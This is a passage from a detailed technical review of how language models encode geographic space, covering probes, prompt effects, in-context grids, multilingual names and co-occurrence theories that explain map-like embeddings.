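Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically within about 1° of a right angle, so even an angle of 70° would be far from chance if the activations varied equally in all directions. They don't, so a researcher should repeat the calculation with shuffled coordinates to find which angles chance would produce. Noise also makes the angles too large. Comparing directions from two halves of the cities would show the smallest angle to expect if cities and landmarks shared the same plane.

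RSA can test the same question, but only with distances between a city and a landmark. Distances among cities and distances among landmarks could each match the ground perfectly in all three arrangements. With shifted copies whose offset $o$ is at right angles to the surface, the squared distance from a city at $z$ to a landmark at $z'$ is

$$\|\phi(z) - \phi(z')\|^2 + \|o\|^2 .$$

The offset adds the same amount to every pair, so the order of these distances doesn't change. With separate directions at right angles, the squared distance is $\|\phi_1(z)\|^2 + \|\phi_2(z')\|^2$, where $\phi_1$ is the surface for cities and $\phi_2$ is the surface for landmarks. This sum doesn't depend on how far apart the two places are. In the example above, Oslo is 67 units from the Great Pyramid and 85 from its own fortress.

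Comparing each landmark's representation with that of its city would also reveal any offset. The differences would average close to zero if landmarks and cities share one surface, but would be nearly the same nonzero vector for every pair if they lie on shifted copies of it.

### Countries and the cities inside them

A country is an area, so it has no single true position. Russia's geographic centre is in Siberia, more than 3,000 km from Moscow. A model could place "Russia" at the country's geographic centre, near its capital or at the average position of the cities that texts mention most. Gurnee and Tegmark's data include some areas, such as US counties, but these are small compared with the map, and their test did not treat countries as a separate category.

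To test whether cities and countries share a spatial representation, a researcher could train a probe on cities outside France and apply it to the name "France". If the probe put "France" near its true position, the country's name would have to contain location information in the same directions as the foreign cities. French cities have to be left out of the training data because "France" might simply be a component in the representation of each one. The probe would then learn to link this component to the centre of France, and would put the country's name there as well.

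The model's representations of cities seem to contain such a country component. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, prompts that named a city and asked for the capital of its country without naming the country. Merin estimated the directions that distinguish countries, then replaced the values along these directions at the city's last token with those from a prompt about a city in another country. The answer followed the swap 79 percentage points more often than with random directions. This component identifies the country, but the result does not show whether neighbouring countries have similar components.

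Dalili and Mahdavi come closest to examining cities, countries and continents together. In Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, they found one group of directions that responds to cities such as Chicago, countries such as France and the continent of Europe. This shared group suggests that the model's subspaces for the three scales are at least partly related, but it contains several directions, and cities and countries could activate different ones. They also plotted the group's activations for 3,552 cities along with their countries and continents, but the plot does not measure how closely the arrangement matches geography.

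Their prompts could also have brought the representations of cities, countries and continents closer together, because each one listed a city, its country and its continent in that order. The model had already processed the name of a French city when it reached "France". Merin found that every word or digit he varied in a prompt left a detectable trace at later tokens, so the representation of "France" probably contained traces of the city. Averaging over many such prompts would mix something that French cities share into the country's representation. Using a separate prompt for each name would avoid this.

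In GloVe's 300-dimensional static word vectors, Barenholtz removed 20 directions along which country names differ, and most of the location signal for places remained. If countries and other places lay on one surface, those directions should have contained most of that signal, so their representations seem to overlap only partly. The comparison is rough, and the probe may have recovered some of the lost information from other correlated directions.

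No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a language model's activations to test a city-trained probe on country names, measure principal angles between the subspaces for different kinds of place, or compare kinds of place with representational similarity analysis (RSA).

It is also unclear whether maps at different scales use the same directions. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted separate probes to the world, the United States and New York, but the probes' accuracy doesn't answer this question. Barenholtz's probes ordered places within countries better once he had removed country membership. This could be because the directions differ between scales, or just because removing the country directions reduced noise.

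Gurnee and Tegmark propose a mesh in which reference points at several scales jointly locate a place. If this is right, we would also expect some difference between scales. The angles between the location directions for the world and those for single countries, with country averages removed from both, would measure this difference.

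## Does the geometry survive a change of prompt?

Most studies of place representations use a single prompt or a few similar ones, so the geometry they find could depend on the wording around the place name. Gurnee and Tegmark describe their spatial representations as robust to changes in the prompt. This could mean that a new probe fitted under each prompt works equally well, that a probe fitted under one prompt also works under the others, or that the distances between places stay the same across prompts.

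A probe trained on one prompt can work on another even if the distances between cities change, and it can fail even if they stay the same. Suppose a model gives each city three numbers, which under the original prompt are its longitude, its latitude and 0, and the probe reads only the first two. If a new prompt swaps those two numbers, all the distances stay the same, but the probe reports latitude as longitude and longitude as latitude. If a different prompt sets the third number to 100 for cities in English-speaking countries, the probe still works, but those cities are now farther from all the others.

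| | Original prompt | Swapped numbers | Added number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | (−9, 39, 0) | (39, −9, 0) | (−9, 39, 0) |
| Dublin | (−6, 53, 0) | (53, −6, 0) | (−6, 53, 100) |
| Athens | (24, 38, 0) | (38, 24, 0) | (24, 38, 0) |
| Does a new probe work? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the original probe work? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Are the distances the same? | Yes | Yes | No |

After the swap, the original probe puts Dublin in the Indian Ocean, at 6° S and 53° E, although no distance has changed. Adding a third number doesn't affect the probe's output, because the probe gives that entry zero weight, but it changes Lisbon's nearest neighbour from Dublin to Athens.

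Refitting is the weakest of these properties. It follows from transfer, since a new probe can use the same weights as the old one. It also follows from stable distances, because if the distances between points don't change, the points can only have shifted, rotated or flipped, and a new linear probe can compensate for any of these.

### Prompts before the name

Gurnee and Tegmark expected the prompt to matter little. A left-to-right model processes a place name before the text that follows it, so training should favour a representation that works for whatever question comes next.

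They tested this by putting different prompts before each name. One was empty, and another asked for the place's latitude and longitude. For the United States and New York sets, they also asked where in the US or New York the place was, to help distinguish places with common names such as City Hall. As a baseline, they put ten random tokens before each name, drawn separately for each place. For some datasets they also wrote the names entirely in capitals.

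For Llama-2-70B, neither the question nor the hints changed R² much. Random tokens lowered it more than the researchers expected, and capital letters lowered it less than random tokens did. The researchers suspect that capitals disrupt the early layers, which combine the fragments of a name into one unit.

The team collected new activations for each prompt, which implies that they also fitted a new probe each time. The scores therefore show only how well a newly fitted probe works under each prompt. They don't show whether one probe would work under every prompt, or whether the distances between places stayed the same.

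The drop with random tokens is also hard to interpret, because the tokens were both meaningless and different for every place. A fixed question may shift all the activations in much the same way, and a new probe can correct for a common shift. Tokens that vary between places can shift each place's activations differently, which adds noise that a probe can't fully remove. Putting the same ten random tokens before every name would show whether the loss comes from the tokens being meaningless or from their varying between places.

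The same activations would be enough to test whether a probe transfers between prompts and whether distances stay stable. A researcher could fit a probe to bare place names and apply it to other places whose names follow the question, then correlate the distances between places under the two prompts. It would be best to run the transfer test both with and without subtracting each prompt's average activation, since a constant shift could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the geometry.

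Godey and colleagues put every place into the question "Where is X in the world?" and used the activations at the last token of the name. In a left-to-right model, text after the name can't change those activations, so of the surrounding words, only "Where is" could have had any effect. They used this one prompt throughout, so their results don't show how much the wording matters.

### Names with more than one meaning

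Context should matter most for ambiguous names. Without context, the representation of "London" presumably fits the English capital better than the city in Ontario, about 5,900 km away. Context can change the activations at a name only if it comes before the name. In "London, Ontario", the activations at "London" are the same as in "London, England", and only later tokens can represent the Canadian city specifically. In "Ontario's London", the form Gurnee and Tegmark used for names with a state attached, the name's last token can already reflect the province.

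Context could move a name's representation without changing the map. To test this, a researcher could fit a probe to unambiguous names and apply it to "Ontario's London". A prediction in Ontario would mean that the context had selected a different point on the same map, while one in the middle of the Atlantic would suggest a mixture of the two Londons. If most names were already clear, Gurnee and Tegmark's hints could have helped with the ambiguous ones and still had little effect on R².

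Karkada and colleagues observed this kind of correction with the months of the year in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024. "May", which is also a common verb, was out of place on the circle of months in every layer when the prompt was only the month's name. When the prompt was "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded over successive layers. The circle was recognisable under both prompts, so context mainly corrected one point.

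Karkada and colleagues mapped US states in Gemma using only the prompt "The location of the US state", which specifies location and should help disambiguate names such as Georgia and Washington. They note that their theory, which derives the shapes of such maps from how often words occur together, does not yet explain the effects of context.

### Questions that bring location forward

The prompt affected the geometry far more in the night-sky study. The sphere was clear in the eight largest components when the prompts asked about closeness in the sky, but not when they asked about other things, such as an object's age. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had started with a more varied set of prompts and kept the kinds that worked better, which asked about an object's immediate surroundings and made clear that the subject was the night sky.

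Since the largest components contribute most to distances, the distances between objects almost certainly differed between the two sets of prompts. This is good evidence that distances change with the prompt, at least for the sky.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich's result is compatible with Gurnee and Tegmark's because the two studies used different tokens. Gurnee and Tegmark used the last token of the name, where the model has to support any continuation, while Berdnikov and Liokumovich used the last token of the sentence, where the model is about to produce a particular word. An object's position in the sky is of little use for predicting the word after "the temperature of X is". A model could therefore represent the position at the name in every case and pass it on to later tokens only when the sentence requires it.

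Berdnikov and Liokumovich fitted one regression to all 25 prompts about closeness, so the same few directions had to work for every prompt. This is only weak evidence of transfer, because all the prompts were in the training data and most were near-paraphrases of one another.

### Rearranging familiar words

A prompt can also give words an arrangement unrelated to their usual meaning. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4×4 grid. They generated a random walk that moved to a horizontal or vertical neighbour at each step, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the resulting sequence of words without mentioning a grid.

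For each word, they averaged the activations over its occurrences in the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages on the first two principal components. In plots made after 200, 400 and 1,400 tokens, the arrangement of the words gradually came to match the grid. A walk of 1,400 words crosses each of the grid's 24 links about 58 times, far more repetition than ordinary text about places would contain.

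To measure the change, they used the *Dirichlet energy*,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} \, \|h_i - h_j\|^2 ,$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation vector of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid and 0 if not. The energy is low when neighbours are close together. It would also be zero if all the words had the same vector, so the team repeated the calculation with standardised activations, which gave similar but noisier results.

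The energy fell as the context grew, and reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at choosing a valid next word. This improvement required more context for larger grids. The team found similar results with rings and hexagonal grids, and in four other models from 2024: Llama-3.2-1B, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

The experiment most relevant to maps used the days of the week, which already form a ring in the model. Park and colleagues put the seven names in a different order on a new ring and showed the model random pairs of neighbours from it. The old ring remained in the first two principal components, and the new one appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, with enough context the model's predictions followed the new order. The prompt therefore changed the distances between the days by adding a second, weaker arrangement to the familiar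 one.

Later work suggests that such arrangements can be unstable. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeated the task with other layouts, including a 5×5 grid. Distances in the models generally matched the layout better as the context grew, but in some cases the structure formed early and then deteriorated. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) used a 6×6 grid and contexts of 64 to 1,024 tokens. In short contexts, the model scored neighbours and non-neighbours about equally as the next word. It distinguished them only in longer contexts.

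### A possible by-product of copying

The model may produce the grid without working out its layout. The blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* attributes the grid to *previous-token heads*, the parts of a transformer that copy information from each token to the next. In a random walk on the grid, the previous word is always a neighbour. A word's activations, averaged over many occurrences, therefore contain a mixture of information from its neighbours, which brings neighbouring words closer together.

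The post tested this by switching off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Without the 32 strongest previous-token heads, the grid broke up and accuracy fell from about 0.90 to about 0.30. The post also switched off the 32 strongest *induction heads*, which find earlier occurrences of the current word and predict the word that followed. Accuracy then fell to about 0.40, but the grid remained. Switching off 32 random heads had little effect.

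In a simulation, adding the average of its neighbours to each of 16 random vectors was enough to produce a clear grid in the first two components. But such a plot can look more like a map than the distances justify. For example, ten words on a ring might start with vectors of length one at right angles to each other, so that every pair is √2 apart. After each vector has received half of each neighbour's, the distances are:

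| Steps apart on the ring | Distance after mixing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 1.73 |

The first two components account for about 60% of the variance and show a perfect ring, but a word three steps away is as distant as one on the opposite side. Mixing produces correct neighbourhoods but does not order the longer distances.

Park and colleagues also found that the components affect the model's predictions. They changed the first two components of a word's activation to match those of another word on the grid. The most likely next word was then a neighbour of the other word in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the change. Copying could explain this too. The change makes the activation more like the other word's, so the induction heads may look up that word's neighbours.

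The dispute isn't settled. The blog post covers only the 4×4 grid, and its author acknowledges that mixing doesn't explain why the grid appears so late, since previous-token heads are active from the start. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* includes a condition to detect copying and concludes that the model doesn't rely on copying alone.

The mixing is a practical problem for maps of real places in either case. If a prompt lists several cities, the distances between their representations may partly reflect the order of the list.

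### Place names in other languages

Writing a name in another language or script can change its tokens even more than capital letters do. "Tokyo" and "東京" may have no tokens in common, so their representations can coincide only if later layers bring them together.

*Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) suggests that this could happen in the middle of the network. In Llama-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM, it found that activations for the same factual questions in different languages became more similar up to the middle layers and less similar in the last ones. Location also becomes readable from Llama-2's activations over the first half of its layers, so the middle layers would be the best place to compare place names across languages.

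*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) comes closer to geography by using facts about cities. It treats the representation of "capital of Canada" as a part for Ottawa plus a part for English. For the Dutch "hoofdstad van Canada", it keeps the Ottawa part and replaces the English part with a Dutch one. Blending the representations from two languages barely reduced accuracy, which was generally between the accuracies for the two languages.

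The blending test doesn't show that the language part is the same for every place, because a model could answer correctly even if that part varied from place to place. If it were the same, Dutch names would form a shifted copy of the English map. Distances between Dutch names would match those between their English equivalents, and an English probe would be off by at most a constant on Dutch names.

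Larger models may keep languages further apart. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave, layer by layer, to answers in the question's language and to their English equivalents. Larger models tended to work in the question's language. Across the study, a stronger preference for that language was correlated with lower accuracy and less consistent answers between languages. If location had separate directions in each language, transfer between languages would fail, even if the distances between places were right within each language.

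None of these three studies measured coordinates or distances between places. *More than Correlation* did fit a single probe to city names in their original languages, but a joint probe can combine separate directions for different languages, just as it can for cities and landmarks. A better test would be to fit a probe to English names and apply it to the Arabic or Japanese names of cities outside its training data.

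### How much of the map is fixed

A model seems to recall a familiar place's location whenever it processes the name, since asking for the coordinates barely improves a probe's accuracy. The distances between place representations are probably less stable, because the rest of the prompt affects how much location contributes to them. The weekday experiment suggests that even a long prompt with a conflicting layout would add to the familiar geography rather than erase it.

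Repeating that experiment with cities would test this directly. A researcher could put Oslo next to Nairobi and Lima next to Seoul on a grid and track both the real map and the new one as the walk gets longer. The real map might be easier to displace than the ring of weekdays, because cities differ in many ways besides location.

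## Why does training on text produce geographic geometry?

Writers tend to mention nearby places together, and this pattern alone can be enough to reconstruct a rough map, even though most text that mentions a place doesn't give its coordinates. Researchers showed this with simple word statistics long before large language models existed.

### Cities in newspaper text

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested whether "cities that are located together are debated together". They took 50 of the largest US cities and samples of 3 to 5 million words from each of three mid-1990s newspapers. In samples this small, Memphis and Nashville may never share a paragraph, so simple counts are unreliable. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore used *latent semantic analysis* (LSA), which builds a table of how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses each word's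 row to 300 numbers. Two cities get similar numbers if they occur among similar words, even if they never occur together.

The researchers computed the similarity of each pair of cities, then used multidimensional scaling to place the cities on a plane so that the distances between them matched the similarities as closely as possible. They used the true coordinates only at the end, to fit the resulting map onto the real one.

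| Newspaper | Correlation for the whole map | Longitude only | Latitude only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| New York Times | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Los Angeles Times | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

All these correlations are statistically significant but modest, and even the best map explains only 28% of the variation in position. But fitting one flat map onto another takes only a few adjustable numbers, compared with thousands for a linear probe, so little of the shape can have come from the coordinates used in the fit. Louwerse and Zwaan also found the pattern by counting co-occurrences directly, and the estimates resembled those of human participants.

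Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, raised the correlation above 0.6 for all three newspapers by changing settings such as the minimum document length. They then supplied the true positions of 49 cities and used the method to place the fiftieth. This barely changed the average correlation under the best settings (from 0.66 to 0.68), but it made the correlation depend much less on the choice of settings.

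In another experiment, they used the known positions of 1,283 other towns and short phrases drawn from about a terabyte of text. They placed each of the 50 cities at the average position of the towns it was most strongly associated with, after removing outliers. The correlation rose to between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on how many towns they averaged. They caution that this version used both far more text and more known positions, so they can't attribute the gain to either alone.

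### From word counts to waves

Karkada and colleagues explain mathematically why compressing word statistics produces a map. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur close together in the text, and $P_i$ the overall probability of word $i$. Their theory uses a table of normalised co-occurrences:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j} .$$

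An entry is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. Methods such as Word2Vec approximately learn the leading *eigenvectors* of this table. An eigenvector $\phi$ assigns one number to each word, and multiplying it by the table only rescales it, so that $M\phi = \lambda\phi$. The factor λ is its *eigenvalue*. Entry μ of the vector for word $i$ is then

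$$W_{i\mu} = \phi_\mu(i)\,\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|} ,$$

so eigenvectors with large eigenvalues contribute most to the distances between words.

The central assumption is that $M_{ij}$ depends only on the distance $d_{ij}$ between places $i$ and $j$, so $M_{ij} = C(d_{ij})$. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry* because moving both places by the same amount leaves $M_{ij}$ unchanged. If the places form a regular grid whose opposite edges join, the eigenvectors of $M$ are exactly waves over the map, of the form $\cos(k \cdot x)$ and $\sin(k \cdot x)$, where $x$ is the position and $k$ sets the wave's direction and frequency.

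Multiplying by $M$ replaces the value at each place with a weighted sum of the values at all places, with weights that depend only on distance. Multiplying a wave by $M$ therefore gives the same wave with a different height. If the weights fall smoothly with distance, a slow wave keeps most of its height because neighbouring places have nearly the same value. In a fast wave, neighbouring peaks and troughs cancel. Slow waves therefore have the largest eigenvalues and come first.

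For places or dates along a line, Karkada and colleagues also derive the height of each wave when $C(d) = e^{-d/\sigma}$, where σ sets how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance. In the limit of many closely spaced points, the height is

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k_n^2}} ,$$

which shrinks as the frequency $k_n$ grows. On a closed ring, such as the months, the frequencies are whole multiples of the slowest one. On a line with two ends, such as historical years, they are not, but the formula for the height is the same. Wikipedia's co-occurrence counts for months and years follow this exponential shape well.

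### Six towns on a line

An invented example shows what this theory predicts for distances. Six towns, A to F, lie at equal intervals along a road, and $M_{ij}$ is $(1/2)^s$ for towns $s$ steps apart. Adjacent towns then occur together about 1.67 times as often as chance would predict, and towns two steps apart about 1.29 times as often. After subtracting the average vector, the first three components are:

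| Component | Eigenvalue | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.23 | −0.23 | −0.56 | −0.59 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.03 | −0.49 | −0.49 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.35 | −0.25 | −0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 | −0.35 |

The first component falls steadily from A to F, so it puts the towns in the right order, although it squeezes them together at the ends. A linear fit of position on this component alone has an R² of 0.94. The second component is equally high at both ends of the road and low in the middle, so adding it doesn't improve the fit. Adding the third raises R² to 0.997.

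With all the components, the squared distance between two towns $s$ steps apart is $M_{ii} + M_{jj} - 2M_{ij}$, which equals $2(1 - (1/2)^s)$. The distances are 1.00, 1.22, 1.32, 1.37 and 1.39 for towns one to five steps apart. Every town has the right neighbours and all the distances are in the right order, but two towns five steps apart are only 1.39 times as far from each other as two adjacent towns.

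The same holds for any exponential $C$. Distance in the model grows with the square root of distance on the ground over short distances and levels off over long ones. So even perfectly regular text would preserve the rank order of distances but not their proportions, and the long distances would differ so little that a little noise could scramble their order. This may help explain weak results in worldwide comparisons of distances. An exponential $C$ also violates an assumption of Modell and colleagues' theorem on path lengths, that similarity falls with the square of the distance over small steps.

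### Reading coordinates from waves

A linear probe can recover latitude or longitude by combining these waves, as it can with historical years. Karkada and colleagues prove a limit on the error when a probe uses only the $r$ largest components. For a regular grid in $D$ dimensions whose opposite edges join, and with waves ordered from slow to fast, some linear probe achieves

$$\varepsilon^2(r) \le \frac{6}{\pi^2} \left( \left(\frac{r}{V_D}\right)^{1/D} - \frac{\sqrt{D}}{2} \right)^{-1}$$

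in the limit of many places. Here $\varepsilon^2$ is the squared error as a share of the total variance, and $V_D$ is 2 for a line and π for a map. The limit falls roughly as $r^{-1/D}$. Halving it takes twice as many components on a line but about four times as many on a map.

For a map, the formula guarantees an R² of at least 0.51 from 12 components, 0.81 from 50 and 0.92 from 200. This fits the results from Llama-2, where a dozen components put places in roughly the right order but accurate coordinates took many more. However, the researchers checked the predicted rate on the years 1900 to 2020 in word embeddings, not on places.

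### The 48 contiguous states

Karkada and colleagues ran their geographic test on the 48 contiguous US states. They built a table in which co-occurrence falls exponentially with the distance between the centres of two states. Because the states are unevenly spaced, the table's eigenvectors have no exact formula, so they computed them numerically. They then compared the eigenvectors with the main components of word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, of the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma (308 million parameters) and of the language model Gemma 2 2B.

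The leading components showed similar broad patterns in all three, with values that changed slowly across the country. Word embeddings with few dimensions matched the geography best. The agreement is encouraging because the theoretical table contained only distances. However, the researchers judged the agreement and chose the table's two parameters by eye, although they say the patterns hardly depend on the parameters. With only 48 points, a gradual change across the map is hard to distinguish from a few large regions with different values. The similarities between states clearly contained other information too, though geography dominated.

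### Deleting the direct evidence

If the map came only from places mentioned together, deleting those mentions should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tried this with the months. In the co-occurrence table for 25,000 words, they set the entry for every pair of months to 0, as if months occurred together only by chance. They then trained embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the deleted entries. (They left out the ambiguous "May" when computing the components.)

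The deleted information survives in other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". The researchers describe this with a hidden variable $t$, the time of year, which makes each word $i$ more likely around its own season $t_i$:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl(1 + g(t - t_i)\bigr) .$$

Here $g$ is highest at 0 and averages to 0 over the year. If words occur independently once the season is fixed, averaging over the year gives

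$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,\bigl(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\bigr) ,$$

where $K$ depends only on the time between the two words' seasons. In this model, the symmetry follows from the hidden variable and needs no separate assumption. The leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while deleting the months changes only 144 entries, so with a large vocabulary the deletion barely affects the leading eigenvectors.

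A second experiment supports this explanation. Ten seasonal words restored the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not.

Karkada and colleagues expect the same argument to hold for geography but do not test it. Barenholtz found that British spellings and the names of American universities help predict longitude, so such words do exist for places. If the argument holds, a model could place two towns correctly relative to each other even if no document mentions both, because each occurs near words typical of its region. Deleting every co-occurrence of two city names and measuring the distances again would test this.

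### Where the symmetry fails

The proofs apply only to word embeddings, and the match with language models is an empirical finding. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn pairwise word statistics before more complex patterns, which would help explain why these statistics show up so clearly in the models' representations. The main version of the theory also assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, but Wikipedia's table has about as many negative as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues give a weaker assumption that allows for this. The theory predicts the frequencies and relative heights of the waves well, but usually not their absolute size.

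Real text also singles out some dates and places. The years of the two world wars form kinks in the otherwise smooth curve of historical years, because so many Wikipedia articles discuss those wars. National borders could have a stronger effect on places, since two towns on opposite sides of a border may rarely appear in the same article. The study does not test borders, but the six towns show what to expect. Suppose a border runs between C and D and cuts every entry for towns on opposite sides to a fifth. The first component changes as follows:

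| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No border | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.23 | −0.23 | −0.56 | −0.59 |
| Border between C and D | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.47 | −0.47 | −0.61 | −0.53 |

With the border, the first component is close to a country label. C and D are now 0.93 apart on it, while adjacent towns in the same country are at most 0.14 apart and no longer in order. The order within each country moves to later, smaller components. This resembles what Barenholtz found in Llama-2-7B, where order within countries became much easier to read after he removed country membership. So the same process could produce a smooth map or something close to a set of country labels, depending on how strongly borders affect what people write about.

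### From flat maps to spheres

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory to other kinds of symmetry, including that of a sphere. If the co-occurrence of two words depends only on the angle θ between their positions on a sphere, so that $M_{ij} = C(\cos\theta_{ij})$, the eigenvectors are *spherical harmonics*. These are the equivalent of waves on a globe, sorted by a degree ℓ, with 2ℓ + 1 patterns of each degree. The embedding of a word at position $p$ consists of the numbers

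$$\sqrt{c_\ell}\; Y_\ell^m(p), \qquad c_\ell = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} C(t)\,P_\ell(t)\,dt ,$$

where $Y_\ell^m$ is a spherical harmonic and $P_\ell$ is a standard polynomial of degree ℓ (a Legendre polynomial). The three patterns of degree 1 are the position's three coordinates on the globe, so on their own they form an ordinary sphere. Degree 2 adds five finer patterns, such as one that contrasts both poles with the equator.

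They tested this on the activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich released from their study of the night sky. In Mistral Large 2, the first four components mainly contained degree 1 patterns mixed with the difference between stars and constellations. The next four mainly contained degree 2, and degree 3 followed. Five of the seven models had this order. The researchers measured the fit by the cosine between each object's predicted and actual directions, where 1 is perfect. The average was 0.92 for degree 1 and 0.73 for degree 2, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 when they shuffled the objects.

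Storan and colleagues conclude that the models represent the sky with spherical harmonics rather than a simple sphere. The two representations have the same topology, because the three degree-1 coordinates already give every position its own point and the higher-degree harmonics only bend the surface.

The evidence from text is weaker. Four old stargazing guides, totalling 131,000 words, gave an average cosine of 0.55 for degree 1, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. But the researchers had picked these four from 24 astronomy books because their word statistics correlated with the true angles, which makes a positive result more likely. In 17 million words of Wikipedia, the correlation was almost zero (0.01), since most uses of the objects' names have nothing to do with the sky. The researchers suggest that large models have simply been trained on much more stargazing text. The models must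 also separate that text from everything else that uses the same names, a step that the theory of word embeddings doesn't cover.

They did not test places on Earth. The theorem would predict a globe if co-occurrence fell with great-circle distance, but it assumes positions are spread evenly over the sphere. Cities are far from evenly spread, and oceans and borders would weaken the symmetry further.

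### Transformers trained on geometry problems

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* varies what a model has to learn about places while keeping the places fixed, which a researcher can't do with ordinary text. Its small-scale experiments use six-layer transformers and seven tasks about real cities, each identified by a random code. A typical line of training text gives the codes of two cities and the distance between them. The other six tasks ask for the compass direction between two cities, the angle or area formed by three, the perimeter of a polygon, whether a city lies inside the outline of several others, and whether two line segments cross. The models never receive coordinates.

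Models trained on a single task arranged the same cities very differently:

| Task | Typical arrangement of the cities |
|---|---|
| Distance | Threads |
| Angle | A two-dimensional sheet |
| Perimeter | Often a sheet |
| Triangle area | Arcs |
| Compass direction | Separate clusters |
| Inside an outline | A diffuse cloud |
| Crossing segments | None, because the model failed to learn the task |

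In every task except the crossing task, linear probes eventually recovered the coordinates with an R² close to 1. This is direct experimental evidence that nearly perfect decoding is compatible with very different geometry. Even the distance task did not produce a map-like sheet.

To compare two models, the study used *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith et al. introduced in 2019. For each model, it builds a table of inner products between all the centred city representations. With $K$ and $L$ as the two tables,

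$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|L\|} ,$$

where $\langle K, L\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and $\|K\|^2 = \langle K, K\rangle$. A score of 1 means that the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation, reflection and uniform scaling.

Excluding the crossing task, similarity scores between models trained on different single tasks were as low as 0.48. When each model learned two tasks, every comparison in layer 5 exceeded 0.84, even when the two models had no task in common. A third task added little similarity in the later layers. No model learned the crossing task alone, but models could learn it alongside any other task. In a model trained on all seven tasks, a plot of the principal components, which were computed without using coordinates, looked like a world map.

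The proposed explanation is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a single task. Predicting ordinary text involves a huge range of tasks, so this could help explain why Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-27B arrange countries so similarly. The study used small models with one architecture and artificial data, so it is uncertain whether the explanation applies to large models.

The study also suggests that a model can learn a map even if nearby places don't appear together more often than distant ones. The training lines combined cities sampled from the whole list, so distance should not have affected which cities appeared together. The models learned the geography from the answers to the questions. Ordinary text contains both kinds of evidence, because it mentions nearby places together and states distances, directions and routes.

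A further experiment fine-tuned the seven-task model to add the 100 invented cities of Atlantis. When the new examples covered only angles, the model improved at every task involving Atlantis. When they covered only distances, it improved only on distances. Mixtures of two tasks that included distance unexpectedly did worse than the better of the two tasks alone. The same happened in a model twice as wide.

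Tasks tended to help each other least when the models trained on them separately had the least similar geometries. This is puzzling, because the fine-tuned model had learned all seven tasks together and seemed to have one shared map. The study reports a correlation but doesn't identify the mechanism.

### Does a statistical origin count against a map?

Some researchers, including Barenholtz, see the success of simple word statistics as a reason for caution. Gatti et al. (2022) go further in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, arguing that even a geographical map requires no spatial computation or dedicated spatial memory. On this view, a map-like arrangement of place names shows that text has geographic patterns but doesn't show that a model reasons about space.

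Gatti et al. also point out that the earlier text statistics did not provide absolute locations and could not distinguish the true map from one with north and south, or east and west, reversed. The theory of Karkada and colleagues has the same limitation if it covers only place names, because flipping a map changes none of its distances. Other words can resolve this ambiguity. "Snow", for example, should occur more often with the names of places near one end of the map of the United States than with those near the other.

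The opposing view is that a map's accuracy matters more than how it was made. A chart of airports drawn only from flight times would still be a map if it put the airports in roughly the right places. People also learn about distant places largely from language. Recchia and Louwerse describe a reader who doesn't know Hayward, California, but sees it mentioned with San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley. The reader can estimate Hayward's location from these associations and the known positions of the other three cities. Their experiments show that such estimates can be accurate but leave open whether people estimate locations this way.

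Unlike that reader, a model trained only on text has no directly observed positions to start from. This affects how its map connects to the world, but the distances within the map could still be right.

The second view is more convincing about geometry alone, because the same arrangement of places preserves the same distances whatever produced it. Knowing the origin does help predict errors. If the geometry comes only from places occurring in similar contexts, the model should place London and New York too close together because both are financial centres, and towns on opposite sides of a closed border too far apart. A model that placed such pairs correctly would have learned more than these associations.

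## Does the model use this geometry in its answers?

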